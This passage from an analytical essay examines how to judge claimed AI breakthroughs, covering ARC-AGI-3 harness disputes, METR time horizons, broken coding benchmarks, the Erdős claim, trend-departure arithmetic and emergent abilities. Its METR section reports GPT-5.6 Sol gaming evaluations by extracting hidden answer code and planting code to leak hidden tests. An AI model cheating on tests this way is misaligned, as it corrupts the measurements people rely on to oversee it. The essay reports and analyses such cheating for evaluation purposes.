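ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It also worries that a more elaborate harness can contain some of its builders' intelligence. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter is much more general than that handmade harness, and TNW points out that any developer can call the features it uses. But those features are part of OpenAI's service, so the 99.9% is a score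 for a whole system.

Interpretations of the result differ more on whether it amounts to AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what frontier models can do, but it is "not claiming that it is AGI". In Newman's terms, the games are a proxy for the ability to learn any skill a person can. They may be a better proxy than chess was, but like chess they have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of the world lacks.

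### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The dispute over Sol was about what counts as a success, whereas the one over Astra was about what surrounded the model. To find Sol's 50% time horizon, METR (2026) ran it on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

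METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and the tasks are beyond its 50% horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the tasks are well within the horizon. If the four cheating attempts are left out, the model succeeds in three of six, or 50%, and the tasks are exactly at the horizon.

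Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed every time if it couldn't cheat. This is probably too harsh, since a model may cheat on a task that it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have succeeded every time. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

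METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Someone could use METR's figures to present Sol as ordinary (11 hours) or as a breakthrough (270 hours).

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible, but because the conclusion relied on the trend, Sol can't also serve as independent evidence that the trend continued. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation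 as formal oversight.

### Faulty coding tests

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, has 500 problems from real open-source software. For each one, a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 to weed out bad problems from an older set. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, the company investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or to the remaining problems.

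OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%, mostly tests that required something the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix without a function of that name failed.

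That share of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so the slow progress may have had little to do with the models.

A second fault raised scores instead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a particular parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then probed its own model and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. A higher score could therefore mean better programming or better recall.

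OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Many had overly strict tests or incomplete instructions, and others had tests so weak that an unfinished fix could pass.

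An 80.3% pass rate is about 587 tasks. The engineers found only 482 of the tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Using the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of the models' improvement was surely real, but nobody can tell from the score how much. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

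### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks which of them remain open.

*Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) recounts Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

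The claim had grown as people passed it on. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it from a modest first post to one by Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, who accurately wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil's phrase "previously unsolved" was inaccurate, though it seems to mean nearly the same thing if you don't know how the website works.

Checking what the model had been told to do would have settled the matter. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), each prompt showed GPT-5 a problem and told it to look online for an existing full or partial answer, even though the website called the problem open. So this was a test of literature search. GPT-5 did well at it, which was a real achievement but a different one from solving open problems. A mathematician looking for an old result often has to guess which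 words its author used, whereas GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem. Bloom himself called this ability useful and impressive.

AI has since produced new proofs as well, but even when a claim to have solved an open problem is correct, the problem's difficulty needs checking. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, cautions that these problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may therefore have stayed open for 50 years because nobody tried very hard to solve it.

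## Measuring whether the event departs from the trend

An achievement can be accurately reported and still surprise nobody. If the best score on a test has risen by ten points a year, another ten-point rise sets a record but gives us little reason to change our forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures surprise by the trend departure, which is how many years ahead of the previous trend a result arrives. It calls a big enough departure a "discontinuity".

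### How to calculate a trend departure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a metric and collect its past records. For a machine that removes seeds from cotton, the metric could be the cotton it cleans per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton each worker cleans per day, or the cost of clean cotton. A new machine might improve one of these far more than the others.
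2. Fix the past rate. This is the average yearly progress between the first and last records in the period that makes up the current trend, so it takes at least two earlier records.
3. Divide the new progress by that rate, to find how many years it would have taken at the old pace.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

As a formula:

trend departure = (new record − last record) ÷ past rate − years since the last record

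In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the result is 95 years early.

Subtracting the years since the last record avoids counting progress that only makes up for a long wait as a departure from the trend. If nobody beats a record for a century, and one invention then supplies a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, the departure is zero.

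Many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year instead of a steady amount. For these, we can do the same calculation in doublings. Suppose a record has been doubling every two years, and a new result a year after the last one is eight times as high. That is three doublings, or six years of progress in one year, so the result is five years early.

The assumed shape of the trend can greatly change how early an event seems. The SS Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. If their growth had followed a hyperbola, a curve that heads toward infinity at a particular date, it was only 11 or 13 years early.

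AI Impacts reports departures of more than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large". It calls a departure "robust" if a researcher judges that the result clearly broke from an established trend. When the past data are sparse or erratic, a new point far from the best-guess line isn't very surprising, so AI Impacts does not count it as robust.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in fields from bridge building to particle physics. Twenty of them had at least one event that came more than ten years ahead of the trend, and 15 had at least one that came more than 100 years ahead. Only ten events produced a departure that was both large and robust. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an improvement in explosive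 power per dollar.

These rates are probably higher than for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, large and robust departures accounted for an average of only 14% of the progress in a trend. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped ahead of its trend by ten or more years of progress.

### AlexNet

Many people credit AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, with starting the deep-learning era. The contest, ImageNet, began in 2010 and asked researchers to write programs that label pictures. Its organisers reported that the winning program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won.

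AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump on three scales. The simplest is the error rate itself. There is no reason to expect it to fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. The second scale is the logarithm of the error rate, which counts how many times the error has halved. The third is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images a program labels for each mistake.

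| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress at the old rate | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Halvings of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

There had been only two earlier contests, so nobody could tell which scale gave the straightest line. The past rate also comes from a single year's improvement, so a small change in one result would change the estimate a lot. On the simplest scale, AlexNet would have been nearly eight years early if the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27% of the images instead of 25.8%, and a little over one year early if it had mislabelled 24.6%.

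So AlexNet, which many people treat as the start of modern AI, fails the ten-year test on every scale. One reason is that it mattered mostly for what researchers did afterwards, which a trend departure doesn't measure. Another is that ten years is a very demanding threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. At the slowest of METR's estimates, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, which gives almost 19 doublings in ten years, or a factor of about 400,000. If the trend had reached tasks that take a person an hour, a model ten years early would have to complete tasks that take about 200 working years. In AI, even a departure of a year or two is large, provided the trend is clear enough to measure it.

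### OpenAI's o1-preview on the ECI

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ECI has enough earlier records for us to calculate a departure. Epoch AI published a table of scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, and it gives these values:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
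| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the previous record) | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the 5.8 points that o1-preview added would have taken 1.9 years. OpenAI released it 0.2 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was about 1.7 years ahead of the trend. By the same calculation, o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, was 2.0 years ahead.

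The figure of 1.7 years depends heavily on the inputs, as these alternatives show:

| What changes | Trend departure of o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 years |
| The past trend starts at Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.3 years |
| o1-preview's score is at the bottom of its 90% interval (132.2) | 0.5 years |
| o1-preview's score is at the top of its 90% interval (139.3) | 2.9 years |
| The scores come from an older Epoch table | 0.2 years |

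The past rate depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes that flat stretch and rises three points a year. If the trend starts with Claude 3 Opus, the rate is 11 points a year, but it covers only four months, in which three more models set records.

The older table, which Epoch AI used for an analysis of data up to December 2025, has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. That entry would make Gemini the previous record and put o1-preview barely ahead of the trend. The newer table has separate entries for the May version, at 127.2, and a September version, at 132.7. The old entry probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date, and this one wrong date apparently removes most of o1-preview's lead over the trend.

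Another objection applies to any rate calculated from the ECI, because the spacing of the scores comes from the assumptions in Epoch's statistical model. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. As with AlexNet's error rate, a different spacing would change the measured departure from the trend.

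In hindsight, we can avoid this problem by checking when models without o1's kind of reasoning reached the same score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. This suggests that o1-preview was less than 1.7 years ahead, although Google may have used some of the same advances in training. o1-preview was ahead of the trend on every version of the calculation, but the lead ranged from a few months to almost three years, so I would not call the departure robust.

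### Jumps and changes of slope

A result can arrive early because of a jump, after which progress returns to its old pace from a higher starting point, or because of a slope change, after which progress is faster and the gap over the old trend keeps growing. Both can happen at once, as they did with superconductors, which are materials that conduct electricity without resistance. In 1987 researchers found one that worked at a temperature AI Impacts puts 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and around then the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year.

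Epoch AI looked for a slope change in the ECI. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, found the best pair of lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase that Epoch rounds to 90%.

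A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the bent line. The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Epoch did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth, and it acknowledges elsewhere that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

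This model could not represent a jump because its two lines had to meet. If reasoning models had lifted scores once and then improved at the old pace, the fit could have shown some of that lift as a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including one with separate lines for reasoning models and other models, where the lines don't have to meet. To test each curve, Epoch fitted it to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, and repeated this with later dates.

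Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models jumped above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers may not have trained models for, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

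We can use the lines that Epoch AI fitted to its September 2026 data to estimate how much the jump and the steeper slope each contributed. The ECI record rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If we extend the slower line to June 2026, 21 months later, the gap grows to about 18 points. The jump accounts for roughly 5 of these and the steeper slope for the other 13, although the jump was easier to notice at the time.

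A slope change also affects how we should judge later models. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, almost exactly on the line for reasoning models but 1.8 years ahead of the older line. Someone still using the older line would have counted nearly every new record as a breakthrough.

AI Impacts' rule is to keep the old trend after one departure and start a new one after two in a row. AI Impacts wrote the rule for larger departures, but it works here too. OpenAI's full o1 model, released in December 2024, was another 0.6 years early, even when the past rate includes the models from September. Someone following the rule would have switched to a faster trend by the end of 2024, about eight months before GPT-5.

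### Choosing the window

The past rate we calculate can depend heavily on which years we use, as METR's time horizons show. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the slowest of these rates and 17 at the fastest.

Suppose a new model has a time horizon eight times as long as the record from a year earlier. That is three doublings, so whether the model is ahead of the trend depends on how long we expect three doublings to take.

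| Past trend starts in | Doubling time | Time for three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 588 days | 223 days early |
| 2023 | 131 days | 393 days | 28 days early |
| 2024 | 89 days | 267 days | 98 days late |

The same model could therefore support a headline about a breakthrough or one about a slowdown. A long window includes more models, so one odd result matters less, but it mixes the present pace with that of years when developers built models differently. A short window better reflects the present pace but includes fewer models. If there is good evidence that the slope changed, as there is for 2024, it makes sense to start the window at the change. Otherwise it is safest to choose the window before seeing the result, or to report the answer for several windows.

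Even the short-window figure is not settled. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Epoch applied its two-line method to an earlier edition of METR's data and found that progress was 40% faster from October 2024, a much smaller change than comparing 196 days with 89 might suggest.

### When models outgrow the test

A test's maximum score also limits how large a departure from the trend it can show. Suppose the record on a test is 92% and has been rising by ten points a year. A perfect score would add eight points, or 0.8 years of progress, so a model five years ahead of the trend would get the same 100% as one ten months ahead.

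Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR has a limited number of long tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on the shape of the curve that METR fits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least that long.

We may learn almost nothing about the trend from a lower bound like this. Suppose the last record was eight hours, set half a year ago, and the doubling time is 131 days. If a new model has a horizon of at least 16 hours, the record has at least doubled in about 183 days. One doubling should have taken 131 days, so the model was no more than 52 days late, but it could have been on time or years early.

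Epoch can extend the ECI by adding harder benchmarks, but the new results change old scores. Epoch put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in the table it used for its slope analysis, at 153.4 in a mid-2026 edition and at 153.1 in September 2026. Shifts of this size hardly affect a trend over several years, but at 14 points a year, the total drop of 0.9 points equals more than three weeks of progress. Anyone who claims that a model was a month early should therefore use scores from a single edition of the table and keep a copy of it.

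## Telling a difference in kind from a difference in degree

A result that arrives years ahead of the trend can simply extend an ability AI already had, and a new kind of ability can arrive on schedule, without a jump in scores. Forecasters care about the difference because improvements in an old ability usually leave its limits in place. If models have only become more reliable at tasks like those they trained on, it makes sense to extend the trend and expect the same weaknesses. But if they have learned to handle unfamiliar tasks, some work that looked decades away may be much closer.

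But a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. The physicist Philip Anderson made this point in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". A single water molecule isn't wet, for example. A small amount of uranium can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but enough of it packed closely together can.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied Anderson's idea to AI in 2022. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Traffic can change sharply, since 10,000 cars might travel a highway in 15 minutes while 20,000 take more than an hour. But a change in kind can also be gradual. As populations grew, people gradually moved from farming into specialised trades, and the result was a very different society.

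One of Steinhardt's AI examples is "grokking", which researchers identified in 2021. They trained a network on small mathematical problems, and after 1,000 steps it got every training problem right and almost every new one wrong. By a million steps it got nearly all the new ones right too. Steinhardt conceded in *More Is Different in Other Domains* (2022) that extrapolating from his four examples was "pretty sketchy", since they might be cherry-picked. He looked at other sciences, found that emergence was very common, especially in biology, and concluded that we should expect it in machine learning by default. That is a reason to expect changes in kind at some point, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular result is one.

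### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

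Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a model that gets most digits right scores about the same as one that gets none. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

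The arithmetic behind this objection is simple. If a task has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Here is what happens with 30 steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 30 right | Longest task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
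| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

The model goes from almost always failing at 90% to usually succeeding at 99%, though the only change is that it makes a tenth as many mistakes. The last column is like a time horizon measured in steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so a steep rise in time horizons doesn't by itself show that models have gained a new kind of ability.

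But a threshold in usefulness can be real even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. Suppose a bookkeeper wants software to reconcile accounts, and each account takes 30 steps. Software that gets 4% of accounts right is useless to her, because checking and redoing its work takes longer than doing the job herself. At 74% she might use it every day. All-or-nothing scoring suits her purpose better than partial credit, while a translator who only wants a first draft might prefer partial credit. To predict when the software will become useful to her, though, we should watch the accuracy of each step, because it improves long before the share of correct accounts rises noticeably.

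Scoring rules also don't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they saw jumps on some classification tasks too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, and then it began to rise, even under smooth scoring rules.

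Chance can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same kind of network many times from different random starting points. Some runs learned the task and others didn't, and the share that learned it changed smoothly with network size. Someone who trains only one model of each size could mistake a gradual change in the odds of learning the task for a sudden breakthrough.

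The table assumes that mistakes are independent, but in real models they are not. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones in the text. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. A weakness that remains with more of the same input but goes away with a new method is better evidence of a difference in kind than a steep curve is.

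### What happened to the claim about o3

The best-known recent claim of a difference in kind concerns OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the test in 2019. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between then and early 2024, but GPT-4o still scored only 5%.

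In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He argued that older models apply memorised procedures, so they fail when none fits. He thought o3 could combine what it knew into a new procedure by searching through possible chains of reasoning, though he admitted he was speculating about exactly how it worked. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

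The strongest evidence for Chollet's claim was that years of scaling up the older models had achieved so little. But there was already reason for caution, because OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the entries in the 2020 competition had between them solved nearly half of the private puzzles, mostly through brute-force search. By late 2024 a large combination of low-compute specialised programs could score 81% on the private puzzles. A high score was therefore possible without the ability that the test was meant to measure, although no general language model had achieved one before.

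The model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different one. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, had tuned it for chat and other products, and gave it less computing power to answer with. By then ARC Prize had published ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles.

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
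|---|---|---|
| Preview, 6 attempts per puzzle (December 2024) | 75.7% | not yet published |
| Preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle (December 2024) | 87.5% | not yet published |
| Released, low reasoning effort (April 2025) | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released, medium reasoning effort (April 2025) | 53% | 2.9% |

The fall from 75.7% to 53% is weak evidence about the original claim, because too many things changed at once. Less computing power, less training on the puzzles, and the tuning for chat could each have lowered the score.

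The 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 was more damaging. Ordinary people can solve these puzzles, and those who tried them took 2.7 minutes on average. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, and the brute-force program that won the 2020 competition scored 1.6%. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score below 30% on the new test, but the released model did much worse. Anyone who had taken him to mean that o3 could adapt to almost any new puzzle had to give up that reading, at least for the released version.

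Still, the same arithmetic that makes gradual progress look like a leap can make a modest weakness look like a total inability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, notes that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning. If every puzzle needed two, a score of 53% would imply about 73% accuracy on each step. A model with that accuracy would complete an 11-step puzzle only 3% of the time. Real puzzles vary more, but the example shows how o3 could have had some ability to handle new puzzles without being reliable enough for long ones.

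Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing power, reached 24%. In 2026, models other than o3 passed 90%. This may not mean that Chollet had been right all along and that the ability only needed time to mature.

ARC Prize itself is less sure. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers could beat both older tests by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. A model with that much practice would rarely meet anything unfamiliar. As evidence that this happened, deliberately or not, ARC Prize cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the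 ARC puzzles do.

Scores above 90% therefore don't show that models can adapt to new problems in general. The evidence better supports a narrower version of Chollet's claim, that reasoning lets models solve puzzles that scaling alone did not. The newest models without reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they may also have had less practice on worked solutions.

The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 then showed how narrow the progress had been. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew from training. Some noticed what an action did but never worked out the general rule, and some finished a level without learning how the game worked. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, so this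 apparent limit lasted about six months from the test's release.

### The bear case and the replies to it

*A Bear Case* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) gives a general reason to doubt claims like Chollet's. It argues that a language model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training data, and others very close to them. A model may be excellent at one task and hopeless at another, even though any person who could do the first could do both. On this view, models seem to generalise because people have a poor grasp of how much the training data contains. Each new model has more templates, so it can go longer before it meets a problem that fits none of them.

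Ruthenis expected reasoning models to improve in areas where a computer can easily check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but not to generalise much beyond them. He also thought they would keep losing their way on long projects, which drift further from anything in the training data. He predicted that language models would be very useful tools by the 2030s, but that AGI would need a different approach.

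ARC Prize reached a similar view a year later. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know a lot about it and the field provides an exact check on their answers. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know little about.

The bear case predicts that test scores will keep rising, so another record on a familiar kind of test should barely change anyone's mind about it. In the comments on the essay, one person challenged sceptics to design a test of general ability that models would not master within a year or so, since models kept mastering the tests people designed. Another replied that those tests all suited language models because they had clear inputs and answers that were easy to check. He proposed having models play new games against average people, take jobs on freelance websites or enrol at a remote university.

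ARC-AGI-3 resembles the first of these suggestions. Its games were unfamiliar, so Astra's performance is harder to explain under the bear case than another high score in mathematics would be. However, the player of a game knows exactly when she has won, and Ruthenis thought models could learn from that sort of clear feedback. Success on a paid project for a client who isn't sure what he wants would be stronger evidence against the bear case.

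Other replies accept that today's methods have limits but deny that these limits will delay AGI for long. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes one such argument from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In this argument, models only need to keep improving at the abilities that speed up AI research, because models that are better at this research could then fix the remaining weaknesses. That works only if AI research is the kind of work that models can do, which is part of what Ruthenis disputes.

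*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that greater scale still produces better results. In the past, when one method stopped turning scale into results efficiently, researchers found another and progress continued. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend without knowing which method will sustain it. If so, a difference in kind between two methods may matter less for predicting dates than it seems to. But one long trend is weak evidence that researchers will always find a new method when they need one.

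Ruthenis objected to this sort of argument by saying that engineers did not invent the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A commenter pointed out that cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and that travel speeds probably rose without a sharp break. Both can be right, because Ruthenis is talking about designs and the commenter is talking about performance. A new design may start out no better than the old one and overtake it later, in which case a chart of the best scores would not show when the important change happened.

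Ruthenis allowed one exception. If AI "solved" mathematics, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail. The newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. This is one commentator's account, and how much the proof shows about AI depends partly on how Claude and Alpoge divided the work. If the proof stands, it can't have been in the training data, because nobody had solved the problem before. Ruthenis could still answer that results are easiest to check in mathematics, and that each step may have resembled something known. He could then keep his doubts about messier work, but it would be much harder to maintain that models can only solve problems very similar to ones already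 solved.

### Four tests

No single measurement separates kind from degree, but four observations help. Each can also mislead.

**A whole class of errors disappears.** Early language models often wrote ungrammatical sentences, but later ones almost never did, whatever the subject. This is more informative than a higher average score because it suggests that a cause of many different mistakes is gone.

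Developers can create the same impression by fixing famous examples. Models used to miscount the letters "r" in "strawberry", and a model trained on that word may still miscount the letters in another. Testers should therefore write new examples of the same kind of error each time. They should write many, because a rare error may not appear in a small sample.

**The ability carries over to tasks the model did not train on.** A new skill should work on problems that require it but look different from those in training. The released o3 failed this test when given harder puzzles, and GPT-5.5 failed it when given games instead of puzzles.

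Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so a model that seems to carry a skill over to new problems may have practiced on similar ones. ARC Prize suspects this happened with the later scores on ARC-AGI-2. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough if developers can generate millions of similar ones to train on, so ARC Prize now recommends making the private problems different in kind from any public examples. A failure can also mislead, because the harness (the software that connects the model to the test) may limit the model's performance, as it partly did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

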